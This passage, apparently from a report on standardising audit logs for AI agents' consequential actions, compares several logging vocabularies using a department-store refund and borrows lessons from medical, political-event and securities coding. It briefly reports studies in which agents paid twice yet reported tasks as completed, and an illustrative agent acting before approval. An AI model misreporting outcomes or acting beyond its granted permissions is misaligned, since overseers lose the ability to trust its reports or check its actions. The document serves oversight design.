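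Li also tested nine models in 25,930 simulated episodes. Most episodes included deliberate faults, so the results do not show how often agents pay twice in ordinary use. The stronger models, told to do everything exactly once, duplicated an action in 0.5 per cent of episodes when only the acknowledgement was lost, 56 per cent when the first request was still in progress, and 74 per cent when the network had delivered the request twice. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained a duplicate, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of them. An outcome code copied from an agent's closing report would therefore be poor evidence of what happened.

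The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent sends with a request so that the service carries out the request only once, even if it arrives several times. When Li made every service accept such keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent. A stable identifier for the operation is just as useful in a log. If both attempts to pay an invoice carry the same identifier, the auditor can see that they belong together. Without it, a double payment looks the same as correct payments of two invoices for 1,200 euros each.

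An unknown outcome may become known later. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) proposes a design in which an action stays in the state "outcome unknown" until the client asks about it, or retries it, under the same identifier. The log should then record the answer in a new entry and keep the old one, because the auditor may have to judge what the agent did while the outcome was unknown.

Liu and colleagues call a retry unsupported if the agent neither reused a valid key nor had proof that the first attempt had ended without effect, even if the outcome was correct. In one test condition, 41 simulated outcomes were exactly right, but 11 of them came from unsupported retries that worked only because the original request happened to have failed. An auditor could not tell those 11 from the other 30 using a log of final outcomes alone.

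### Eight things that can go wrong

Trofimov and Novikov list eight "anomalies", patterns in which an agent's effects do not match how its task ended. For each one, they work out what a tool must provide for software to prevent it. A log only has to reveal the anomaly afterwards, and the last column lists the requirements derived for that.

| Anomaly | Example | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|
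| Duplicated effect | The agent pays one invoice twice | One identifier for the operation, shared by all attempts |
| Missing effect | The agent closes an order on the assumption that an unconfirmed payment worked, but it did not | An outcome for each action, separate from the outcome of the task |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent refunds a payment without knowing whether it went through | A link from the refund to the payment, and what the system knew at the time |
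| Uncompensated residue | The agent calls off a trip but cannot return the flight ticket | Reversibility, and whether the cancellation worked |
| Premature effect | The agent sends a job offer before approval, and the manager then says no | Times of the effect and of the decision |
| Contaminated speculation | The agent sends invitations naming a room, then cancels the reservation | A link to the earlier effect that the action relied on |
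| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible updates to one document | An identifier for the resource, with its version |
| Phantom compensation | The agent withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it | Who could see the effect, and from when |

The duplicated payment, the missing payment and the orphaned refund all start with a payment whose outcome is unknown. The agent can retry the payment, carry on as if it had worked, or try to undo it, and any of these may be wrong.

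The other anomalies can arise even when every outcome is known. In another of the paper's examples, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget, so the agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel. The airline does not refund the flight. A log that records only success or failure could show all three actions (two bookings and a cancellation) as successes, although the customer has lost 900 euros and has no trip.

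A yes-or-no field for "reversible" would be better than nothing, but Trofimov and Novikov argue that no single scale from reversible to irreversible is enough. For example, deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, but it matters a good deal whether the deletion comes before or after another agent's changes. A record of how someone could undo the action and until when, such as "free cancellation until Friday", would be more useful to an auditor.

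Undoing an action does not remove it from history. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was charged twice. The refund should therefore have its own entry, linked to the charge, and the original entry should stay unchanged.

Trofimov and Novikov do not claim that their list is complete, and they leave formal proofs to later work. They also exclude planning mistakes, policy breaches and tools that their makers described incorrectly, so if an agent booked a flight to the wrong city, the effect history could still look perfect. Developers also cannot get all the necessary information from the tools, because by Trofimov and Novikov's analysis, MCP's standard labels do not fully express any of the eight capabilities that prevention would require.

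### Naming the mechanism or the effect

A code can name the mechanism, such as "payment tool called", or the effect, such as "refund". Mechanism codes are easy to get right, because the software can copy the tool's name into the log without anyone interpreting it. If someone later disputes what the call did, an auditor can check the tool's name, its inputs and its result. But mechanism codes do not match across firms, even if the log format does, as with the department store's "process_adjustment". Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and concluded that logs with the same structure do not necessarily have the same meaning.

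Effect codes can match across firms, but choosing one requires judgement, and the system may have to choose before anyone knows whether the action had an effect. A workable compromise is for the code to name the agent's intended effect and for a separate field to record the outcome. The invoice would then have two entries coded "pay invoice", one with the outcome "unknown" and the other "confirmed".

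The second entry should not be coded "retry". *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) points out that retrying a payment that has already gone through duplicates it and corrects nothing. An auditor who added up the "pay invoice" entries would miss a payment coded "retry".

Political scientists have a similar problem when they turn news reports into coded records of who did what to whom. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a hunger strike under PLOVER, a vocabulary of political events. An activist who announces the strike gets the code THREATEN, one who carries it out gets PROTEST, and one who ends it gets YIELD. These codes suit a researcher measuring tension between two parties, but someone counting hunger strikes would have to search all three, each of which also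 covers many other events. An AI agent can similarly promise, pay or cancel a refund. For an audit, it seems better to keep "refund" as the code and record the stage in a separate field.

### Few broad codes or many narrow ones

The Open Event Data Alliance's *PLOVER* describes a version of the vocabulary with 18 codes. PLOVER's predecessor, CAMEO, had about 250. In PLOVER, a "mode" field records how an event happened and a "context" field records why. Its designers hoped that human coders would agree more often if the categories were broad and distinct.

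Results from He and colleagues fit that hope, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. Four language models, all small by current standards, sorted events into 15 PLOVER categories using a detailed codebook. They averaged 0.63 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights every category equally and has a maximum of 1. When the researchers merged the same answers into four groups, the score was 0.81, and with only "cooperation" and "conflict" it was 0.91. Merging categories removes every confusion between them, so some improvement is almost automatic. A code as broad as "case resolved" would be hard to misapply to a closed case, but an auditor would learn little from it about what the system did.

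Narrow codes preserve the distinctions that auditors need but take more work to assign. Cimino (1998), in *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century*, observes that a general practitioner may not want to choose between fine subtypes of diabetes, while a specialist may insist on them. Cimino therefore recommends several levels of detail in one vocabulary. The levels for refunds might be "money out", "refund" and "partial refund". An auditor can combine narrow codes but can't split a broad one, so a comparison of forty firms can only be as detailed as the least detailed log.

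Detailed codes can also expose staff to closer supervision. *Classifying Nursing Work* describes how the designers of a vocabulary for nurses' work defined each intervention but left its steps open, partly to protect local autonomy. An agent's log would raise the same concern for the managers who approve its refunds.

Separate fields, or qualifiers, keep the number of codes down. Suppose a vocabulary has six actions, three outcomes, three degrees of reversibility and a distinction between full and partial. It would need 108 codes if every combination had its own, but only 14 values if each distinction had its own field. Cimino describes the same choice for fractures, where listing every type for every bone produces absurdities such as a compound greenstick fracture of a tiny bone in the middle ear.

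Combining parts is more flexible but harder to use, and it allows two ways of recording the same thing. If one firm logs "refund" with the qualifier "goodwill" and another uses a single code for "goodwill refund", an auditor who searches for only one form will miss the refunds logged in the other. The vocabulary should define the single code as equal to the combination, so one search can find both.

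### When one call does several things

One call to a department store's payment tool might send the money, close the claim and email the customer. If the call gets a single code, the number of entries matches the number of calls, but someone has to decide which effect matters most, and the others go unrecorded. If one entry carries three codes, every effect is recorded, but anyone who adds up the codes will count more actions than there were calls. The neatest solution is probably to log each effect as a separate entry and give all three the same operation identifier, so that an auditor can count either effects or operations.

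The vocabulary also needs a rule for actions that affect many people. A firm could log an email to forty customers as one entry with forty recipients or as forty entries. If two firms choose differently, their counts will differ by a factor of forty. The Open Event Data Alliance chose to record a single event that can list several parties, whereas the earlier practice was to duplicate the event.

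### Who decides what is consequential

Firms and customers may disagree about which actions are consequential. A refused refund of 4 euros matters little to a marketplace, but if its AI agent wrongly refuses 50,000 of them, customers lose 200,000 euros in total.

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) study classifications of diseases, of nursing work and of race under apartheid, and argue that every category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They consider this unavoidable and not bad in itself, but they call it an ethical choice and therefore dangerous. Their argument applies especially to a logging threshold, because a customer whose refusal fell below it has no entry to point to, not even a badly coded one.

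The draft European and international standards let each firm set its own threshold for logging an action, which can reduce both costs and the amount of personal data in the log. But a firm has an interest in setting a high threshold, and different thresholds make comparisons between firms unreliable. If the department store logs refunds of 50 euros or more and the electronics chain logs refunds of 10 euros or more, the store will appear to pay fewer refunds. An amount in euros is also a poor way to decide whether to log actions such as deleting a customer's photographs.

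The alternative is to log more and let readers filter. Readers can then recover any event they filtered out, which they couldn't do if it had never been logged. Designers of political datasets have tried both approaches. PLOVER dropped CAMEO's categories for public statements and appeals. *Creating a Real-Time, Reproducible Event Dataset* (2016) describes the Phoenix dataset, which puts routine events in their own class so that users can easily remove them.

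For audits across firms, a regulator or standards body should probably set a minimum for what firms log and leave them free to log more. Each log should also state the threshold it uses. The auditor could then ignore the chain's refunds below 50 euros and fairly compare the two firms' larger refunds.

### When to allow "other"

No vocabulary covers everything, so designers usually add a residual code such as "other". Cimino would reject such codes because they mean only that no other code applies, so their meaning changes whenever the list does. Suppose agents log vouchers as "other" in 2027 and the vocabulary gains a "voucher" code in 2028. The number of "other" actions will fall even if the agents' behavior hasn't changed.

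Forbidding residual codes also has a drawback, because an action that fits no code may end up under a wrong one. In the Phoenix dataset, "fight" was among the most common codes, partly because the software's dictionaries assigned many events to it by default. This is worse than coding those events as "other", because a reader would take them for fights.

It helps to separate the reasons for using a residual code. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, lists ten such labels, including "don't know", "not stated" and "none of the above". *Terminology binding with SNOMED CT to bridge differences in information structures* describes a case where the reasons were not kept separate. Two cancer report forms offered the options "other breast surgery" and "not specified", which doctors would have chosen in the same situation. The people who linked the forms to a standard medical vocabulary translated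 one option as "not recorded" and the other as "operation on breast", so a search for breast operations would have found only some of the cases.

An action vocabulary could have separate values for "no code fits", "the system does not know" and "nobody recorded it". If an agent can identify an action as a refund but not which kind, it should use the general code "refund". The value "no code fits" should require a short written description of the action, so that the vocabulary's maintainers can see which new codes they need.

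How often an action occurs is a poor guide to whether it needs its own code. Star cites the official classification of occupations in Australia and New Zealand, which puts occupations held by too few people into residual categories. Star notes that "Prime Minister" would fall into a residual category under that rule. An agent may delete a company's only backup once in ten years, and an auditor should not have to look for that deletion under "other".

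### Changing the list without breaking comparisons

Cimino's central rule for revisions is that the meaning of a code never changes. Maintainers may give it a better name or retire it, but may not delete it or use it for something else. For example, many patients once diagnosed with "non-A, non-B hepatitis" had what is now called hepatitis C, but renaming the old code "hepatitis C" would be wrong because some of them may not have had it.

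Cimino also recommends identifiers that carry no meaning. If "refund" has the code 1200 because it belongs to group 1000, moving it to another group means changing the code. *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure* describes how the World Health Organization's current classification of diseases gives each concept an identifier that will never change. SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies*, a teaching guide based on the January 2026 edition of a large clinical vocabulary, still uses Cimino's requirements as its headings.

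New codes cause the least disruption when they are placed under existing ones. *Expanding the OMOP common data model to support extracorporeal life support research* describes how researchers added 134 concepts to a shared medical data model in February 2024 and linked them to broader concepts, some of which already existed. A search for a broader concept can then include the new ones. If a vocabulary splits "refund" into "refund owed by law" and "goodwill refund" in 2028, it should likewise keep "refund" as the broader code for both. An auditor can then compare total refunds in 2027 and 2028, but not goodwill refunds, which had no separate code in 2027.

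Without such a link, a translation table may be the only remedy, and it can lose information. PLOVER's table merges three CAMEO codes for violence into ASSAULT, so nobody can work back from ASSAULT to the original code. It also splits CAMEO's YIELD into CONCEDE and RETREAT according to the third digit of the old code, which is impossible for a dataset that kept only the first two digits. The version of PLOVER that He and colleagues used has a YIELD code again, so a reader cannot tell from the name "PLOVER" which list applies. Every log should state which version of its vocabulary it uses.

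### The required contents

An entry for a consequential action would need the following, in addition to the approvals and the chain of delegation:

- A code for the intended effect, from a vocabulary with definitions. What kind of thing did the agent try to do?
- The tool's name, its inputs and its result. Would another person have chosen the same code?
- An identifier for the operation and another for each attempt. Did the agent pay two invoices, or one invoice twice?
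- The outcome (confirmed, failed or unknown), with the time and source of that knowledge. Did the money move, and what did the system know when the agent took its next step?
- The amount or extent, such as euros, files or recipients. Was the refund full or partial, and was it within the agent's limit?
- The resource and the person affected. Whose money or file was it, and did another agent change it too?
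- How someone could undo the action, and until when. Could the firm have prevented lasting harm?
- A link to any later compensation, which has an outcome of its own. Did the firm put the mistake right?
- Links to the task and to any earlier effect that the action relied on. Did the agent act too early, or rely on something that it later withdrew?
- Who could see the effect, and from when. Might an outsider have acted on it before the agent withdrew it?
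- For a residual code, the reason for using it and a description in words. What did the agent do that the vocabulary does not cover?
- The version of the vocabulary and the logging threshold, which the firm can state once for the whole log. Can the auditor compare this log with another, and does a missing entry mean that nothing happened?

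## The vocabularies on offer, compared on one refund

No existing vocabulary for AI agents covers all of these contents, and in most of them the log entry for a refund would not include the word "refund". Their designers largely follow computer security, where engineers have tried since the 1990s to agree on a common list of audit events. The earlier lists mostly named generic operations on data, such as "create" and "update".

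### Four earlier attempts

In 1998 the Open Group, a consortium of computer companies, published a preliminary specification called the Distributed Audit Service (XDAS). It gave numeric codes to events such as creating an account, starting a session or changing a data item, so that one tool could read the audit records of many systems. Few vendors adopted it, although Novell later built a second version into some of its products.

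Health care had more success. RFC 3881, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2004, defined an audit message for access to patient data. Each message had a one-letter action code (C for create, R for read, U for update, D for delete, E for execute) and an outcome code with four grades, from success to major failure. The committee behind DICOM, the standard for medical images, took over the format. IHE, a body that specifies how hospital systems should work together, then built it into a security profile that hospitals could ask for when buying software. FHIR, a newer standard for exchanging health records, still uses the five letters.

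MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, began work on Common Event Expression in the late 2000s. The specification combined a dictionary of field names with tags for the object, action and result. MITRE had not finalised it when the government sponsor ended the funding and work stopped.

DMTF, an industry body for systems management, published Cloud Auditing Data Federation in 2014 so that customers could get audit records in the same format from different cloud providers. Each event records who acted, on what, with what outcome, and who observed it. The outcome can be "success", "failure", "unknown" or "pending". The open-source cloud software OpenStack adopted the format, but the largest commercial cloud providers kept their own formats.

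The quality of the codes probably mattered less than whether a large buyer or another standard required them. RFC 3881's five letters are not very precise. A refund could be C, because it creates a payment, or E, because the agent runs a payment program.

### Agent Audit Trail

*Agent Audit Trail* (2026), a logging format by Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI, is the most detailed of the current proposals. It requires twelve fields in every record, including the time, the agent, the session, the action type, the outcome and a hash of the previous record.

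Sharif's draft is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the IETF and that lapses after six months. The current version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. Its "Standards Track" label shows only the status the author intends for it. The IETF's page for the March version lists it as an individual submission with no publication stream, so it is not an IETF standard. Its account of other standards is also unreliable. For example, it describes ISO/IEC 24970, the logging standard, as covering life-cycle processes.

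The action type must be one of seven codes:

- "tool_call", when the agent calls a tool;
- "tool_response", when the tool replies;
- "decision", when the agent decides something itself;
- "delegation", when it passes work to another agent;
- "escalation", when it refers a matter to a person or a higher authority;
- "error";
- "lifecycle", for events such as starting, stopping and changes of configuration.

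Nearly all of these name mechanisms. Looking up an order, paying a refund and deleting a backup are all "tool_call", and can be distinguished only by the tool's name.

Refusals are harder still to find. If the agent turns the customer down, the natural code is "decision" with the outcome "success", because the agent completed the decision. If the agent tries to pay and a policy check blocks the payment, the outcome is "denied". The customer gets no refund in either case. A "decision" record must also state the type of decision, but Sharif gives only examples, such as "approve" and "reject", so one shop could write "reject" and another "claim_declined".

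The five outcomes are "success", "failure", "timeout", "denied" and "escalated". None of them means "unknown". A payment whose acknowledgement was lost would probably be logged as a "timeout", although the money may have moved.

### Before or after the action

In the August version, Sharif added a mandatory field for whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. A log written only afterwards can show that a payment happened but not that anyone checked it first. Decisions with the outcome "denied" or "escalated" must now have a record written before the action. Systems that are high-risk under the EU's AI Act must also write a record before any action that moves money or changes something outside the system, and should add a second record with the result. A shop's refund agent is not normally high-risk, so the shop could still log its refunds only afterwards.

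The new field changes the meaning of "success", which means the agent had permission to proceed if the record is from before the action, and the action worked if the record is from afterwards. An auditor who counts every successful "tool_call" could therefore count one refund twice, or count a payment that had permission but then failed.

Sharif's own example shows how easily this goes wrong. An agent transfers 500 pounds in a session of six records:

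1. The session starts.
2. The agent calls a tool to check the payee against a sanctions list.
3. The tool replies that the payee is clear.
4. The agent decides to approve the payment.
5. The agent calls the payment tool.
6. The session ends.

The record of the sanctions call is marked as written before the action, while the record of the payment is marked as written after it. An auditor who counted only "after" records of tool calls would find the payment but miss the sanctions check. The "before" record also gives the call's duration, 145 milliseconds, which could not have been known until the call ended. Marking a record with the wrong phase breaks Sharif's rules, but a validator cannot detect the error from the label alone. A timestamp from an outside authority, which Sharif makes optional, would help because the auditor could compare it with the bank's time for the payment.

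### Who writes the record, and why an agent was stopped

Sharif lets an agent write its own records only at the two lowest of five "trust levels", which describe how well others can verify the agent's identity. At the higher levels, a separate component, such as a gateway, should write the records and sign them with its own key. Sharif argues that this component has no incentive to omit or alter records. That is reasonable if the concern is the agent, but the shop may also own the gateway, and the shop has an interest in how its refusals look. Sharif also suggests in the appendix that a compliance team or an outside auditor could run a second, append-only copy of the log.

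There are nine reason codes for denied actions: insufficient trust, a capability the agent lacks, a replayed request, a reused one-time number, an outdated timestamp, a revoked agent, a sanctioned party, steps in the wrong order and an unknown action. Most of these concern identity and security. None covers an amount over the agent's limit, the reason a shop with a 200-euro rule would need most often. Firms may add their own codes with a prefix, such as Sharif's example "ACME_LIMIT_EXCEEDED", so every firm could use a different name for the most common business reason for stopping a refund.

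### The common information model

Mishra and Sharad, whose gateway attaches delegation identifiers to an agent's actions, also propose a vocabulary called a common information model. Its four basic verbs are "read", "write", "share" and "invoke". Optional qualifiers record whether the action crossed the organisation's boundary, what kind of resource it touched, how sensitive that resource was, and whether the recipient was the user, a team, the organisation or an outsider.

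The verbs describe effects in more detail than Sharif's action types do. A search for "share" with the qualifier "external" would find every document that any agent sent outside the firm, whichever tool it used. By Mishra and Sharad's own count, shared fields of this kind reduce an investigator's query from 5 to 14 steps of joining and translating logs to 1 to 3 steps, though they did not time any investigators.

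The gateway chooses a verb based on the name of the tool's operation and the type of resource, without reading the content. Operations called "get" or "download" become "read"; "update" and "edit" become "write"; and "addMember" and "createLink" become "share". No rule covers payments. A refund could be "write", because it changes a record in the payment system, or "invoke", because it starts a process. The department store's "process_adjustment" is harder to classify because it handles vouchers and corrected invoices as well as refunds, and a rule based on names would give all of them the same verb.

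If an operation is ambiguous, Mishra and Sharad suggest logging its original name and setting the outcome to "unknown" until someone clarifies the operation. An auditor who finds "unknown" then cannot tell whether the payment's outcome is in doubt or the gateway could not classify the operation.

Firms may add verbs such as "search" and "delete", which can break comparisons if the query isn't updated to include them. In the paper's worked example, an agent reads a spreadsheet, searches customer records, writes a memo and posts it in a restricted channel. The second event is logged as "search", but the paper's standard query for everything a delegation touched matches only the four basic verbs, so it would miss the customer records. Mapping "search" to "read" would solve the problem.

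Only seven fields are required: the time, the event identifier, the delegation, the person who gave the authority, the agent, the tool and the verb. The outcome is optional, and there is no field for an amount. The model is a research proposal that no standards body has published, and the paper does not present it as a complete schema for companies.

### OpenTelemetry and the security schema

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programmers a common way to record what their software does, mainly for finding faults and measuring speed. Its basic record, the span, describes one timed operation. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists nine operation names for generative AI. Four concern a model's work with text or data ("chat", "generate_content", "text_completion" and "embeddings"), one is "retrieval", and the others are "create_agent", "invoke_agent", "invoke_workflow" and "execute_tool".

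An earlier page, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, gives emailing a colleague and completing a financial transaction as examples of what agents do. Both would normally be logged with "execute_tool" in the name field. A shop could not put "refund" there instead, because the conventions require a listed name whenever one applies.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends, but does not require, including the tool's name in the record of a tool call. It leaves out the call's arguments and result unless the firm opts in, and warns that they may be sensitive. The record includes an error type only if the call fails. Programmers often keep only a sample of their spans to save money. A sample is fine for measuring speed, but an auditor could not check a particular refund if its span had been dropped.

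These names are provisional. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* says that the project has moved the conventions to a separate repository and no longer maintains the old pages. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) dates the move to June 2026. The new repository had no official release by 21 August and still marked the conventions as "Development". Wang also mentions a "plan" operation, which is not among the nine. Older software should keep using its older version of the conventions by default, so two organizations can both follow OpenTelemetry and still log different fields.

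Amazon Web Services, Splunk and other companies launched the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) in 2022 so that security products could exchange events in one format. It is now a Linux Foundation project. It has numbered releases and wide support among security vendors, but it is an industry schema, not a standard from a body such as ISO. Its class for calls to a software service offers the activities create, read, update and delete, with separate values for "unknown" and "other". A refund would probably be logged as "create". Mishra and Sharad note that OCSF standardises fields but treats delegation as an optional annotation.

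### The agent auditing architecture

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) starts with who should keep records and leaves the codes for later. The user's system records prompts and approvals, the agent records its actions and delegations, and the outside service records what it carried out. A shared identifier links these records, so an auditor could compare the shop's record of the dishwasher refund with the payment service's.

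They propose four types of record: interactions with people, actions, delegations, and changes in what the agent has permission to do. The last type is unusual, and it is useful because it lets an auditor work out what the agent was allowed to do at, say, 10:05 on a given day. Each of these records lists the old permissions, the new ones and the cause of the change, such as a user's approval.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz's sample records show why the order matters. The agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, but the user doesn't approve write access to the calendar until 10:02. The records share a trace identifier. If they described one real run, an auditor would want to know why the agent wrote to the calendar before the approval. The records are only illustrations, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz call the field names placeholders.

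This document is also an individual Internet-Draft, written by people at Ericsson and the research institute Fraunhofer SIT. Its intended status was informational, so it would not have become a standard even if the IETF had published it. The May 2026 version expired on 19 November.

### The refund, side by side

In the refund that followed the department store's rule, a manager approved 480 euros at 10:02, and the agent paid it at 10:05 by calling "process_adjustment". The table shows what each of the four agent vocabularies would record. OCSF would add little to the comparison, because its "create" is about as broad as "write".

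| | Agent Audit Trail | Common information model | OpenTelemetry | Auditing architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action code | "tool_call" | "write" or "invoke" | "execute_tool" | "action", with the type "api_call" |
| Name of the operation | "process_adjustment" | "process_adjustment" (optional) | "process_adjustment" (recommended) | "process_adjustment" |
| Amount | Only as part of a hash, unless the store fills in an optional cost estimate | No field | In the arguments, if the store opts in | No field in the sample record |
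| Outcome | "success" | "success" (optional) | No error type | In the payment service's record |
| Manager's approval | A request to the manager, and an optional note that a person intervened | No field | None, unless the approval runs through a tool | A change in the agent's permissions |
| Whose authority | The agent and session only | The delegation and the person who gave it | No field for a delegation | The chain from person to agent |

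The word "refund" appears nowhere in the table. A consumer authority that counted "tool_call", "write" or "execute_tool" entries would also count many other kinds of action. It could search for "process_adjustment" at the department store, but the other two shops don't use that name.

The Agent Audit Trail also has no natural place for the manager's answer. An "escalation" record shows that the agent asked, and Sharif defines a "decision" as one that the agent makes autonomously. The optional field for human intervention seems to be meant mainly for a person who overrides the agent, since it has a space for the action the agent would otherwise have taken. A manager's approval can be recorded there, but two shops might well record it differently.

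### Testing the records on the 200-euro rule

We can test the rule on prior approval with the same four refunds. Refund A was for 150 euros and had no approval. The others were for 480 euros each. The manager approved B before payment and C after it, and nobody approved D.

An auditor could not decide any of the four from the compulsory or default fields alone in the Agent Audit Trail, the common information model or OpenTelemetry. The next table assumes that the log is complete and that the store also fills in every optional field in the most helpful way, but adds no fields of its own.

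| Vocabulary | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit Trail | complies | complies | undecidable | undecidable |
| Common information model | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| OpenTelemetry | complies | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Auditing architecture | undecidable | complies | undecidable | undecidable |

Refunds C and D both broke the rule, but no vocabulary lets the auditor establish a violation. The common information model lacks both the amount and the approval. OpenTelemetry can supply the amount, which is enough to clear refund A. The auditing architecture can supply the approval and its time, which is enough to clear refund B regardless of the amount.

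The Agent Audit Trail comes closest. Its optional fields can show that refund D was for 480 euros and that nobody approved it. But the store's tool is called "process_adjustment", so the action might have been a corrected invoice, to which the rule does not apply. A and B comply whether or not they were refunds. If the tool were called "pay_refund", or the record had a shared code for the intended effect, the auditor could find that C and D violated the rule, provided that the amount and approval were also recorded.

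A store could also do better by having managers approve refunds through a tool and by turning on the recording of arguments and results. OpenTelemetry's spans would then contain the amount, the approval and the time of each. All four refunds would be decidable if the arguments also showed that the payment was a refund. An auditor would still have to learn what each firm calls these things in its arguments, because OpenTelemetry does not standardise the names.

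### Why the amount is missing

Under the Agent Audit Trail, the software must not store raw inputs or outputs in audit records, and it stores only a hash of each tool call's parameters. In the 500-pound example, the payment record contains the hash, the tool's name and its server's address, but not the amount or the payee.

The figure of 500 pounds appears only once, in an optional field called "cost_estimate" in the record of the decision to approve. Sharif defines the field as the estimated cost of the action, which can be broken down into computing, calls to services and tokens. It would be equally reasonable for one shop to enter 480 euros for the dishwasher and another to enter 3 cents for running the model. An auditor who applied the 200-euro rule to the second shop's log would clear every refund, however large.

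The privacy reasons for hashing are serious. The parameters of a refund may include the customer's name, address and card details, and a complaint about a medical product may reveal an illness. Audit logs are kept for months and shared with people who had no part in the original conversation. Kuehlewind and Birkholz add that prompts and replies often contain confidential business information, and that a record in a shared transparency log may reach more people than the original exchange did. OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default for similar reasons, and because of storage costs.

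A hash lets an auditor check the original if someone has kept it. Sharif requires firms that retain raw data for debugging to put it in a separate system with its own access controls, linked to the log by the record's identifier. The auditor could ask for the parameters of the dishwasher refund, compute their hash and compare it with the one in the log. If the two matched, the auditor would know that nobody had changed the amount since the agent made the call.

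This depends on the firm keeping the original for as long as the log. Sharif recommends that firms keep audit records for at least 6 months, or 12 for high-risk systems, but does not require them to keep the raw data at all. If a shop deleted its debugging data after a week, it would still have the hash, but nobody could recover the amount. The auditor also needs the parameters in exactly the form the software hashed, because "480" and "480.00" produce unrelated hashes. Sharif prescribes a standard form for whole records but not for these parameters.

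Hashing gives only limited privacy. Anyone who knows the other parameters of a refund can work out the amount by hashing every possibility. There are 100,000 possible amounts from 1 cent to 1,000 euros, and hashing them all would take about a second at the speed Sharif reports for one record. Including an unpredictable value among the parameters, such as a random request number, would prevent this. Sharif recognises that a hash can still count as personal data, since firms must be able to find records that contain personal data "even in hashed form".

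Erasing a customer's data creates another gap. Sharif's rules replace the record with a "tombstone", which keeps the identifier and time but drops the tool's name and the hash of the parameters. The action type changes to "lifecycle" and the outcome becomes "success", whatever it was before. The tombstone records that the original was a "tool_call", but an auditor can no longer tell that it was a payment. If dissatisfied customers are more likely to ask for erasure, the refunds that remain in the log will look better than the full set did.

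One less drastic design would log the amount openly and hash or omit the name, address and card number, because the 200-euro rule does not require them. The amount and time might still identify a customer to someone with other information, but the risk is much smaller. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting content for a particular auditor when a record has to include it. That would suit refunds well because the shop's staff and contractors could handle the log without seeing the amounts, and the consumer authority could read them without asking the shop for another file.

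### What a translation loses

Suppose the department store uses the Agent Audit Trail and the marketplace uses the common information model. The consumer authority wants to translate both logs into one vocabulary. The vocabularies would code the four steps of the dishwasher case roughly as follows.

| Step | Agent Audit Trail | Common information model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up the order | "tool_call" | "read" |
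| It compares the photograph with the returns policy | "decision" | No event, unless it uses a tool |
| It pays the refund | "tool_call" | "write" or "invoke" |
| It tells the customer in the chat | "decision", if the shop logs it at all | No event, unless it uses a messaging tool, which would be "share" |

Translating the marketplace's log into the Agent Audit Trail turns both "read" and "write" into "tool_call", so the action code no longer shows the difference between looking at an order and paying out money. To translate the log back, the authority would have to guess the original verb from the tool's name.

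Translation in the other direction loses different information. The authority has to choose among four verbs for each "tool_call", and it has no rule for translating "process_adjustment". "Decision" and "escalation" records have no equivalent, so the store's refused claims are lost, along with its requests for approval. The refused claims are among the consequential actions that the authority most wants to count.

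The outcomes do not match either. "Success" carries over only from records written after the action, while "failure" carries over unchanged. "Timeout" becomes "unknown", which is arguably an improvement. "Escalated" has no counterpart, and "denied" has to become "failure", which merges a refund that the store's policy blocked with one that failed because the payment system was down.

Two of the seven compulsory fields in the common information model would also be empty, because the Agent Audit Trail does not require the name of the person who gave the authority or an identifier for the delegation. It records when one agent passes work to another, but its session numbers have the weakness that Mishra and Sharad describe, since one delegation may cover several sessions. The translator could mark these events as "unbound", the model's label for an action with no known delegation. This would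 be misleading, because the manager may well have delegated the task and the store's format did not require a record of it.

A common vocabulary for translation would therefore have to be more detailed than either of these. It would probably be easier to add a short list of effects, such as "refund", "refuse claim" and "delete", to the formats firms already use. In the Agent Audit Trail, the code could go among the details of the action, where software that reads the log should preserve fields it does not recognise. Sharif also asks for a public registry of action types, open to anyone with a published specification, but the action type field holds only one value, so "refund" would displace "tool_call". The common information model accepts extra verbs and free-form labels, and a shop could attach its own field to an OpenTelemetry span. If the same code appeared in all three places, the authority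 could find the refunds without translating the rest of the log. It would still need the amounts, and each shop would have to apply the code correctly.

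## Compulsory event codes in securities trading and automated driving

In securities trading and automated driving, regulators already require competing firms to record their actions using the same codes. US brokers must report each step in the life of an order to buy or sell shares, with a separate code for each step. Makers of some automated cars must record when the car took over the driving and when the driver took it back.

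### Rebuilding the crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell about 5 per cent in five minutes and recovered soon afterwards. More than 300 shares and funds lost over 60 per cent. Some that had cost $30 or more moments earlier sold for a cent or less. Many traders suspected that buyers had suddenly withdrawn. To check this, economists at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, needed each share's order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell that are open at a given moment.

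The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), which adopted a new reporting rule, describes how difficult it was to reconstruct trading from separate records. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers, ran an audit trail called OATS that left out activity on the exchanges. Several exchanges kept their own trails, with different fields and formats. SEC staff could combine these sources to show the trading in one share over a period, but they could not rebuild the order books. They had no reliable way to remove duplicate orders or to put events from different sources in order.

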